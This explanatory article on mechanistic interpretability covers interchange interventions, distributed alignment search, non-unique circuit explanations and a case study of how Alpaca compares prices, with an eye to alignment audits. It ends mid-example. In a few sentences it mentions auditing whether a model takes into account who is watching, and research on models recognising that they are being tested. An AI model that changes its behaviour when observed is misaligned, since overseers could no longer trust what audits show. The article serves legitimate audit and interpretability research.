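# Who chooses the high-level hypothesis when auditors test a model's internal algorithm

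## How a proposed algorithm is tested against a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out, and to state that algorithm in terms a person can follow. Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight and every intermediate number. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction*, a mathematical treatment of the field, that these numbers account for everything the network does, but that people can learn very little from them in that form. Researchers therefore look for a shorter description, such as "it adds the first two numbers, then adds the third".

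An alignment audit investigates whether a model has undesired objectives or behaviours. Good answers on test questions may not settle this, since two networks can give the same answers using different algorithms, so claims about a model's internal algorithm are useful to auditors. Suppose an auditor reports that a model computes X by doing step A and then step B. Experiments can test this claim, but they take A and B as given, which leaves open where those steps came from.

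According to *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a researcher normally supplies the algorithm first, then either tests a network against it or trains a network to follow it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) write in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that no systematic method exists for deciding which algorithms to try.

### The terms

When a network processes an input, each of its neurons takes on a numerical value. The full set of these values is the network's state. Researchers usually study the state one layer at a time, as a list of numbers (a vector).

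A high-level hypothesis is a proposed algorithm, with named intermediate variables, that the network is said to carry out. Papers also call it a high-level model, a causal model or a candidate algorithm. A mapping specifies which part of the network's state stands for each variable, and which numerical values of that part correspond to each value of the variable. Papers call a mapping an "alignment", a term unrelated to AI alignment.

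The basic experiment is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its internal state with the state that part had on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the proposed algorithm, replacing a variable's value with the value it takes on the source, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's.

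Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when such changes always have matching effects. Write $N$ for the network, $H$ for the hypothesis and $\tau$ for the mapping. Then $H$ is a causal abstraction of $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every permitted intervention $i$,

$$\tau(N_i(x)) = H_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x)).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same thing as translating first and then intervening on the hypothesis. Real networks seldom meet this standard exactly, so researchers report a proportion, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

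$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[\tau(N_{b\leftarrow s}) = H_{b\leftarrow s}\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of base and source pairs in the test, and $b\leftarrow s$ is the output on base $b$ after a swap from source $s$. The bracket equals 1 if the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction and 0 if it doesn't, so IIA is the fraction of swaps that produce a match. If every input is paired only with itself, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

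*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the formula compares only outputs, using the hypothesis's output after the swap and ignoring the variables and mechanisms behind it. Two hypotheses that predict the same outputs for every swap in the test will therefore get the same score under the same mapping.

### A worked example

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use a task that psychologists have long given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one.

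The hypothesis is a small logic circuit with four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the same, $B_2$ is 1 if $A_3$ and $A_4$ are the same, and the answer $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the same. These variables come from an earlier proposal by psychologists about how people solve the task, not from a network.

The network is one the three researchers built by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output $Y$. Every unit applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The first hidden layer computes

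$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

The first two units add up to $p=|x_1-x_2|$, the gap within the first pair, and the last two add up to $q=|x_3-x_4|$. The second hidden layer holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$, and the output is

$$Y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q|-0.99p-0.99q\big).$$

The network's answer is 1 when $Y$ is zero and 0 when $Y$ is positive. The minus signs are needed because, with $+0.99$ in both places, the input (0,1,0,1) would give $Y=1.98$ and the answer 0. The right answer is 1, since both pairs are mismatched. Geiger sets the corresponding weights to −0.999999 in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a tutorial with code for a larger network of the same design.

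The mapping assigns $B_1$ to units 1 and 2 of the first hidden layer and $B_2$ to units 3 and 4. Each variable counts as 1 when its two units are equal. Take (1,1,0,1) as the base and (0,1,1,1) as the source, and swap $B_2$:

| Run | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $C$ by the hypothesis | First hidden layer | $Y$ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0,0,0,1) | 0.01 | 0 |
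| Source (0,1,1,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0,1,0,0) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Base, with $B_2$ from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, units 1 and 2 keep their base values and units 3 and 4 take the source's values. The hypothesis predicts that the answer changes to 1, and it does. This pair is a good test because the base and the source both give 0 without the swap, so the network couldn't have passed by copying the source's answer.

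There are 16 possible inputs and so 256 ordered pairs for swapping $B_2$. All 256 match, and IIA is 100%.

That score measures the hypothesis and the mapping together. Suppose an analyst maps $B_2$ to unit 4 alone, reading a zero there as "same". The swap in the table still works. But unit 4 is also zero when the second pair is (1,0), whose values differ, so only 176 of the 256 swaps now match the hypothesis, an IIA of about 69%. If the test set happens to contain no input whose second pair is (1,0), 12 inputs remain, and the faulty mapping passes all 144 swaps between them, even though the network and the hypothesis are unchanged.

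### When a variable is spread over many neurons

The hand-built network has two units that represent only $B_2$, but trained networks rarely devote units to a single variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that no grouping of whole neurons matched the circuit in a network trained on the same task, but that researchers found the circuit after rotating the layer's coordinate axes.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what "a different angle" means with a network of two hidden neurons that computes the logical AND of two inputs. The hypothesis has two intermediate variables, one holding each input. In the network each neuron holds a mixture of both:

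$$H_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad H_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

The output is $H_1+H_2-1.8$, and a positive number means True. With (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source, swapping the first variable gives the hypothesis two true inputs, so it predicts True. Swapping neuron $H_1$ gives −0.26, which is False. An analyst who stopped there would reject a correct hypothesis. If the analyst first rotates the pair $(H_1,H_2)$ back by 20 degrees, the coordinates become exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.08, which is True.

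In a real network nobody knows the angle in advance, and a layer may have hundreds of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation:

1. The analyst fixes a hypothesis, a layer, and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy.
2. The analyst uses the hypothesis to label a training set. Each example contains a base, one or more sources, the variables to swap, and the output the hypothesis predicts.
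3. A program runs the base and the source through the network and takes the vector at the chosen layer from each run.
4. It rotates both vectors with a matrix $R$, copies the variable's dimensions from the source into the base, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its computation.
5. It measures how far the output falls from the prediction and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent, a procedure of many small corrections, to shrink the difference. The network's weights and the hypothesis stay fixed throughout.
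6. The final $R$ is the mapping, and its IIA is the hypothesis's score.

Steps 2 and 5 matter to who chooses the hypothesis. The training labels come from the hypothesis, so DAS searches for the view of the network that best fits that hypothesis. DAS cannot suggest a different hypothesis.

On the same/different task, with a trained network of 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first hidden layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60 there, and the neuron-by-neuron mapping closest to the learned one reached 0.73. With the same settings, DAS scored 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50, which is chance, in the third. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they are stronger evidence that a good mapping exists than that it would hold on new inputs.

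In plain DAS, the analyst also has to find the number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns this number too. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) still uses the basic method, applying it to a Llama language model, again with the algorithm's own outputs as the training labels.

### Two strategies

DAS follows what Méloux and colleagues call the "what-then-where" strategy, in which the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches the network for it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes this process as going through a set of hypotheses and keeping those that match most closely.

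In the other strategy, "where-then-what", the researcher first looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that produces the behaviour in question, and then works out what the circuit does. The usual score is the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, gives a different output from the whole network. Interpreting the circuit's parts then takes both data analysis and human judgement. For instance, a researcher might collect the inputs that activate a component most strongly and look for what they have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction between the two strategies, describing them as finding components for given roles and finding the roles of given components.

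The hand-built network suggests that the analyst's ideas can affect the result even when the analysis starts from the network. Without the last two units of its second hidden layer, which carry the −0.99 weights, the network still answers all 16 inputs correctly. The circuit error is zero, so an analyst looking for the smallest circuit would leave those units out. But suppose the objects can be numbers other than 0 and 1, and the input is (0,1,0,3). Both pairs are mismatched, so the right answer is 1. The full network gives 1 because $2-0.99-2.97$ is negative, while the reduced circuit has $Y=2$ and answers 0. Whether the two units belong to the circuit therefore depends on which inputs the analyst thought of trying.

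The interpreting step leaves the same kind of choice open. On inputs of 0 and 1, units 3 and 4 of the first layer can be described equally well as detecting whether the members of the second pair match or as measuring the distance between them. These are different concepts, and these inputs give no reason to prefer either.

### Where a person chooses

| Choice | Propose an algorithm, then search | Find a circuit, then interpret it |
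|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Which task the algorithm must solve | Which outputs the circuit must reproduce |
| Candidates | Which algorithms to write down | Which readings of the circuit to consider |
| Variables | Which intermediate steps to name | What to call each component's job |
| Test inputs | Which bases and sources to pair | Which inputs to run, and what replaces the removed parts |
| Permitted mappings | Which layers, how many dimensions, rotations only or something looser | Which groups of neurons may form one part, and which values count as which |
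| Passing score | What IIA is high enough | What circuit error is low enough |

The first choice is what kind of description to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts researchers in the 1990s, who modelled recurrent networks as finite-state automata (machines that step between a fixed set of states), with most researchers today, who would look for a circuit.

The choice of hypotheses and variables can determine what a perfect score means. For the same/different network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested three hypotheses of their own choosing, all of which solve the task. With the settings that gave 1.00 for the hypothesis with both relations, a version that represents only the first pair's relation scored 0.90, and one that stores only the first object's identity scored 0.52, so the test distinguished between them. In a second experiment, they used BERT, an older language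 model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. A hypothesis with a variable for "the first word entails the second" reached 100% IIA. After it passed, they tested a finer hypothesis and found that the same part of the network's state could be separated almost perfectly (an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98) into two stored word identities. This showed that the network was storing the two words, and that the relation between them was the researchers' interpretation.

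Test inputs can matter as much in a real language model as in the toy network. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves a name from a list of ten short statements about who filled what with which drink. They tested the hypothesis that the model tracks the position of the statement being asked about. Across all inputs, only 24% of pairs gave the predicted result when swapped in both directions. When they kept only questions about the first three statements and the last one, IIA was 90%. An analyst who happened to write prompts only about the ends of the list would have reported a strong result for a hypothesis that mostly fails in the middle. Li and colleagues also discarded inputs that the model gets wrong, as is common. This separates errors in the interpretation from errors by the model, but it leaves the model's errors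 unexplained, and an auditor may care about those most.

Some limit on the permitted mappings is necessary, because without one nearly any network would count as implementing nearly any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the same/different task. It computes $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and then computes $D_2$, the final answer, in one step from all four inputs. It never works out separately whether the second pair matches. Yet an analyst can define $B_2$ as "$D_1$ and $D_2$ are the same", and the original hypothesis then fits perfectly. Geiger and his colleagues are willing to say that this circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they doubt that saying so explains much. Most researchers allow only linear mappings such as rotations, reasoning that later layers can easily read information stored that way.

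There is also no agreed passing score. The theory of approximate abstraction leaves the cutoff to the analyst. Papers also compute IIA differently. Méloux and colleagues compute it for each variable separately, while Li and colleagues count a pair as a success only if the swap works for every variable in the hypothesis. Scores near 100% or near chance are fairly easy to interpret, but many results fall in between. In one experiment, Li and colleagues found a site with an IIA of about 0.78 for a variable representing the network's final answer. The site turned out to track one part of the calculation, which happened to equal the final answer on many inputs.

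In that last experiment, Li and colleagues also tried to automate some of the choice of hypothesis. They trained a small GPT-2 model on a logic puzzle whose answer was $(o_1 \wedge o_2)\vee o_3$, which is logically equivalent to $(o_1\vee o_3)\wedge(o_2\vee o_3)$. They began with a hypothesis containing only the final answer, sorted the inputs by whether swaps between them worked, and used the sorting to decide which variable to add next. Two rounds recovered the first formula and ruled out the second. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) goes further and proves that, for a restricted family of systems, an algorithm can learn the high-level description from measurements of the system. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own method works only within a task somebody has already defined, and mostly on hypotheses with a single variable. They had also described the puzzle's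 inputs in terms of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ before the search began.

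## A small XOR network that fits thousands of explanations

Li and colleagues used a logic puzzle with two equivalent formulas for its answer, and their tests ruled one out. Tests don't always leave just one candidate. Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and check each one. They found that tens of thousands of explanations fit a network that had learned XOR, one of the simplest functions in logic.

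XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs, A and B, and is true when exactly one of them is true. It has only four possible input combinations, so an experimenter can test any claim on all of them. The network is also tiny, which limits the number of ways to select some of its parts or match them to an algorithm's steps. Nobody could check every possibility in a language model with billions of weights, so an analyst who finds one explanation that passes can't tell how many others would have passed too.

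### Two ways to compute XOR

Many formulas compute XOR. Here are two, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

$$(A\lor B)\land\lnot(A\land B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(A\land\lnot B)\lor(\lnot A\land B).$$

The left formula is the first on Méloux and colleagues' list. It computes whether at least one input is true and whether both are. The right formula computes whether only A is true and whether only B is true.

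| A | B | A∨B | A∧B | A∧¬B | ¬A∧B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate values preserve different information. The left-hand formula has the same intermediate values for (0,1) and (1,0), so they don't show which input was true. The right-hand formula's intermediate values do show this, but they are the same for (0,0) and (1,1), so they don't show whether both inputs were true or neither was.

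Some networks fit only one of the two. One example has two hidden neurons, $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1)$, and outputs $h_1-2h_2$. It computes XOR, and its hidden neurons have the values 1 and 0 on both (0,1) and (1,0). An auditor can test the right-hand formula by taking the value of $A\land\lnot B$ from a source input and swapping it into the base (0,0). The formula predicts 1 if the source is (1,0) and 0 if the source is (0,1). The hidden layer is identical on both sources, so the network's output must be the same after either swap, and no mapping of the formula's variables onto that layer can pass the test. An interchange intervention can therefore reject a formula that gives the correct output for every input.

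### How many explanations passed

An explanation of this kind consists of an algorithm and its location in the network. In these counts, two explanations are incompatible if they have different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Non-uniqueness means that incompatible explanations meet the same standard of evidence. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability, the statistical term for when data cannot determine the value of a quantity.

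They tried both strategies, where-then-what and what-then-where. For the first, they went through the possible circuits and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour without error.

They then interpreted each circuit as a set of logic gates. A neuron's value is a number, so the interpreter must decide which numbers count as 0 and which as 1, and this choice can change the gate. In the two-neuron network above, $h_1$ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. It is an OR gate if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2. The rest of the circuit rules out some readings. Here $h_2$ is an AND gate, and if $h_1$ were one too, the output neuron would receive the same labels for (0,0) and (0,1), even though their XOR values differ. Far more readings remained possible in the trained network, whose 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations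 each, or 45,543 in total.

For the second strategy, the researchers wrote down 56 formulas for XOR. To test a formula, they assigned its intermediate variables to groups of neurons in every permitted way and kept the mappings that had an IIA of 100% and included no unnecessary neurons. They tested only two of the formulas on this network, and both fitted, with 159 perfect minimal mappings in total.

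These totals include some disagreements that hardly matter. Méloux and colleagues also report a second XOR network, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, where the test was informative because it eliminated all but four of the 56 formulas. The formulas also vary in how much they differ. The first two on the list have the same intermediate steps apart from negation, so choosing between them changes little except the labels. Formula 39 adds a real extra step, so an analyst who reports it makes a different claim about what happens inside the network.

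Larger networks allow more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by one count and from 8 to 3,700 by another. Networks trained on several logic functions together still fit more than one explanation, although they have less spare capacity and might be expected to fit only one. The researchers also found 3,209 circuits in a network for recognising digits. These figures are best read as lower bounds because the searches behind them can be narrow. The 159 mappings, for example, come from just two formulas.

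### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that some properties of explanations, such as simplicity, are reliable signs of truth, and that interpretability researchers should favour the explanations that have more of them.

Simplicity does shorten the list, but Méloux and colleagues object that it still leaves many candidates. The 159 mappings, for instance, were already minimal.

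*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which simplicity cannot be used to choose between explanations, even in principle. A model has one input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes each copy it, so $A=X$ and $B=X$, and the output is $Y=A\lor B$. The analyst tests a circuit by setting every node outside it to zero. The circuits containing only A, only B, and both nodes all give the right output. The two smallest circuits are the same size, and exchanging A and B leaves the model unchanged, so any rule for choosing one over the other must rely on something other than the model's structure, such as the order of the names.

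More interventions settle this case. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the model's output to 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0 because it omits A. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. An analyst who had insisted on the smallest circuit would have discarded that circuit at the start.

This network's builders knew where its two pathways were, so they had an obvious intervention to try. In a large network, a pathway may matter only on certain inputs, and finding interventions that would distinguish the candidate explanations is an unsolved problem. The paper also proves that adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, so an auditor who may run only a few kinds of intervention should expect more explanations to fit.

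Simplicity also fails to single out one explanation in a real language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 on sentences that name two people, say that one of them gave something away, and stop just before the recipient's name, which should be the other person's. They searched for small subnetworks that could do the task with every other connection switched off, and penalised the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the resulting subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and perfect accuracy, but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both.

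They also found a subnetwork of just three connections that got 86.7% of the sentences right, which looks like the essential core of the mechanism. Yet when they removed any one of the three from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or above. When they barred all three from the search, they could no longer find a subnetwork with accuracy above 80%. But when they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, each group had good subnetworks without any of the three. Whether these connections are essential therefore depends on whether the analyst treats the sentences as one task or two.

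### Statistical remedies

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a neuroscience study from 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that the standard analysis of the time detected brain activity related to the people's emotions. The interpretability paper argues that its field needs safeguards like those neuroscientists later adopted.

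Its most concrete proposal is to compare each finding with what the same method finds in networks with random weights. The analyst makes $B$ randomised copies of the network, applies the method to each, and records how well the resulting explanation fits. If $T_b$ is the score for copy $b$ and $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the real network, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

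A small $p$ means that randomised networks rarely match the real one. With twenty randomised copies, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, about 0.048, just under the customary threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a label from a network's internal state. Probes on BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the network. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on the randomised copies. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the word representations that enter the network, and random layers preserve it.

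This comparison filters out explanations that would fit almost any network. It helps less with non-uniqueness, because two incompatible explanations can both fit the trained network better than they fit random ones. To address this, the paper recommends reporting every explanation consistent with the evidence. In the example with two copies of $X$, an analyst who had tested only circuit accuracy should write that either pathway is sufficient, instead of naming one. Analysts should also report how much their results vary with the data and their own choices.

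The paper proposes that researchers also state which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations they considered, and how they measured error. It acknowledges that an analyst could still choose these so that a favoured explanation wins. Disclosure would at least let readers see that the researchers considered only a few explanations, and treat that restriction as an assumption.

### Whether an auditor needs a unique explanation

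Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. They consider it good if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Several explanations can therefore be good at once, just as a city can have both a street map and a transit map. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view as one way to respond to their own results.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) take this position in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, which defends DAS. Critics had argued that the method can produce illusions by making a normally inactive part of the network affect the output. Wu and colleagues answer that such effects reflect how networks represent information. They illustrate multiple explanations with the computation $x-x+x$, which copies its input in two ways, since either positive term can count as the copy. They judge a hypothesis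 by how well it lets a researcher control the model's behaviour through interventions, which IIA measures.

This approach has gained ground in industry. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards work that it can measure on concrete tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), in which adding a vector to the model's internal state had worked better than more complex methods.

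The pragmatic reply is enough when an auditor only needs to know what will happen. To find out whether an intervention stops a model from giving dangerous instructions, the auditor can apply it, measure the answers on many prompts, and report the result. If five incompatible algorithms all predict that result, the auditor doesn't have to choose between them.

It is not sufficient when the finding concerns the steps themselves. If a network fits both XOR formulas, an auditor who tested only the left-hand one might report that the network keeps no record of which input was true, while an auditor who tested only the right-hand one would report that it does. Their reports would contradict each other even though each auditor could predict every output and control the network through the variables they had found. Alignment audits can raise such questions too, such as whether a model takes into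 account who is watching before it answers. A clean result is a claim that some step is absent, and a hypothesis that passes without that step is weak evidence for the claim if nobody has tested a rival that includes it.

The reply also assumes that the competing explanations are interchangeable in use, which researchers can check. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but each worked on the other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The same tests can detect functional differences, and did so in small networks that used two separate rules. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits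 that are not functionally interchangeable, so an auditor relying on the pragmatic reply would need to run this check on the model being audited.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic view but warns that a test of usefulness can also give false positives if nobody compares the result with a randomised network.

### How far the toy result carries

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs and one binary output, which leaves little behaviour for an explanation to match. A richer task might rule out more candidates. Chen and colleagues add that Méloux and colleagues use a different notion of circuit from the one common in language model research, so the counts don't transfer directly. The enumeration proves that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but it gives no estimate of how many explanations would fit a given language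 model.

Later studies have looked for the same problem in pretrained models, where researchers can't list every explanation. Besides finding the pair of subnetworks that share 4.1% of their connections, Chen and colleagues ran 20 separate searches on the same GPT-2 task without penalising overlap. The resulting subnetworks averaged 99.95% accuracy, and only 20 connections appeared in all of them.

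Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, returned to exhaustive testing by narrowing the question to 12 chosen neurons at a time. He tested all 4,096 subsets of them in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. In one example, he asked the models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but the models answered "Simba" when he replaced the 12 neurons' values with those from a question about the main character. Across questions of this type, replacing all 12 values changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, replacing the values in either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough to change it.

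The overlap depended on how sure the model was. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the model weakly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data and had at most 11 questions per model, so the pattern is tentative. His lists are complete only within the 12 neurons he selected, so in the nine strong-preference cases with no separate subsets, an alternative could still exist among the neurons he left out.

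## Four hand-written hypotheses about how Alpaca compares prices

Researchers who study a large language model can't list every candidate explanation, so they pick a few by hand. *Interpretability at Scale*, the 2023 paper that introduced Boundless DAS, documents this choice unusually clearly. Five Stanford researchers wrote down four algorithms, tested each on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions, and reported all four results. The paper was among the first to run interchange interventions on a model of that size.

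### The task and the candidates

The researchers gave Alpaca a price range and a price, both between $0.00 and $9.99, and told it to say yes only if the price fell within the range. They wanted a task that needed an intermediate step and that the model could do, but few tasks met both conditions in 2023. They had tried math, logic and coding problems on several models of similar size, mostly without success. Even on the price task, Alpaca made too many mistakes when the range was narrower than $2.50 or wider than $7.50, so they kept the width between those limits. Alpaca then answered correctly 85% of the time.

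All four hypotheses solve the task perfectly, so no list of questions and answers could separate them. They differ in what they compute along the way. Here is each one with a price of $9.50 and a range of $3.50 to $8.50:

| Hypothesis | Intermediate variable | Value for $9.50 | Last step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Is the price above the lower bound? | True | 9.50 is above 8.50 | No |
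| Left and Right Boundary | The same, plus: is the price below the upper bound? | True, False | Both must be true | No |
| Mid-point Distance | The middle of the range | 6.00 | The distance, 3.50, is more than half the range's width, 2.50 | No |
| Bracket Identity | The range itself | 3.50 to 8.50 | 9.50 is outside it | No |

Swaps can distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose this example is the source, and the base has a price of $1.50 and a range of $2.50 to $7.50. The right answer is no for both, so neither input gives a yes without the swap, as in the same/different example. Under Left Boundary, the swap changes the base's variable from False to True, and the hypothesis predicts yes because the price is below $7.50. Left and Right Boundary also predicts yes if only its first variable is swapped. Under Mid-point Distance, the swap changes the midpoint to $6.00, which is $4.50 from the price,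 so the prediction stays at no. Bracket Identity also predicts no, because $1.50 is outside the source's range.

### The search and its results

Alpaca has 32 layers, and in each one it represents every token (a word, part of a word or a digit) as 4,096 numbers. The researchers examined seven layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. For each combination of layer and token, they trained a 4,096-by-4,096 rotation, with about 16.8 million parameters, on 20,000 examples and measured IIA on 1,000 new ones. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the rotated dimensions.

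The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds and kept the best result, because a low score may only mean that gradient descent got stuck. Each run took about an hour and a half on one GPU, and the whole project took about two weeks on two eight-GPU machines, so testing another hypothesis required noticeably more compute.

As a baseline, they also measured IIA with random rotations in place of trained ones. It was about 0.50 for the two boundary hypotheses and about 0.60 for the other two. The baselines differ because each hypothesis is tested with its own swaps, and some kinds of swap change the predicted answer less often than others. When the prediction rarely changes, a network whose output is unaffected by the swap still matches it most of the time.

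| Hypothesis | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA after training |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and Right Boundary | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point Distance | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket Identity | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

Both boundary hypotheses slightly exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85, which can happen when a swap changes a wrong answer to a right one. The high scores were concentrated around layer 10, a token or two after the price, where the boundary variables were clearest, and later at the final token, just before the answer.

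### What the test could and couldn't rule out

The test rejected two reasonable hypotheses. A person might solve the problem by finding the middle of the range, and a programmer might store the range as one object, so plausibility alone would have given no grounds for dropping either.

The tests don't fully rule out the rejected hypotheses. The researchers swapped one token's state at a time, because rotating ten tokens together would have needed 1.6 billion parameters and more memory than their GPUs had. They also searched only from the price onward. The range comes earlier in the prompt, and later tokens can attend to it directly, so Alpaca could have kept the range in those earlier tokens. The scores of 0.70 and 0.72 also cover 40% and 48% of the distance from the 0.60 baseline to the model's accuracy of 0.85, and the paper doesn't explain what the network was doing in the cases that matched.

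The two hypotheses that passed don't contradict each other, since Left Boundary is Left and Right Boundary with one check unspecified. The more serious gap is that neither specifies how the network compares two numbers. It could decide whether 3.50 is above 2.50 by comparing the dollars and then, if they tie, the cents, or by subtracting one number from the other and looking at the sign. Both methods produce the same True or False, and the swap replaces that value after the network has computed it, so both predict the same outputs and get the same IIA. An auditor who wanted to know why Alpaca gets 15% of prices wrong would probably need to know which method it uses.

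The result also depended on which hypotheses the researchers tested. If they had tested only the last two, the best score would have been 0.72, and the paper would have reported finding no good account of how Alpaca does the task. If they had tested only Left Boundary, readers would have learned of one check instead of two. The researchers acknowledge that even an IIA of 100% would identify a correct structure but "perhaps not the only correct abstraction", and that a failed search proves little because they are "limited by the space of causal models we think to test ourselves". In an appendix, they add that many other algorithms solve the task and that they tested only some.

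The researchers were more thorough in testing whether the mappings were real. They trained a mapping for Left Boundary on a single range, $5.49 to $8.49, and it worked just as well on $2.51 to $5.51. For Left and Right Boundary, IIA fell only to 0.83, both when they put irrelevant sentences in front of the prompt and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". It was still 0.71 on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, which suggests that the model often makes the same comparisons even when its final answer is wrong.

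Reviewers had asked whether IIA was trustworthy, so the researchers also ran the search on a LLaMA model of the same size with random weights, which can't do the task. Some mappings reached 69%, about the score from always giving the more common answer. One run found directions that made the model say "dog" and "give". All of these mappings fell to 0% on the robustness checks. The checks therefore exposed false mappings that IIA alone could not, at least when the mappings were linear. Non-linear mappings are harder to check.

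### Swaps that work through an unused path

A mapping can pass tests on new inputs and still mislead, because a learned direction may work by switching on a path that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and named the Alpaca study among those that use learned directions. Wu and colleagues answered the objection in their defence of DAS.

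Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It has three hidden units and one output:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3=x.$$

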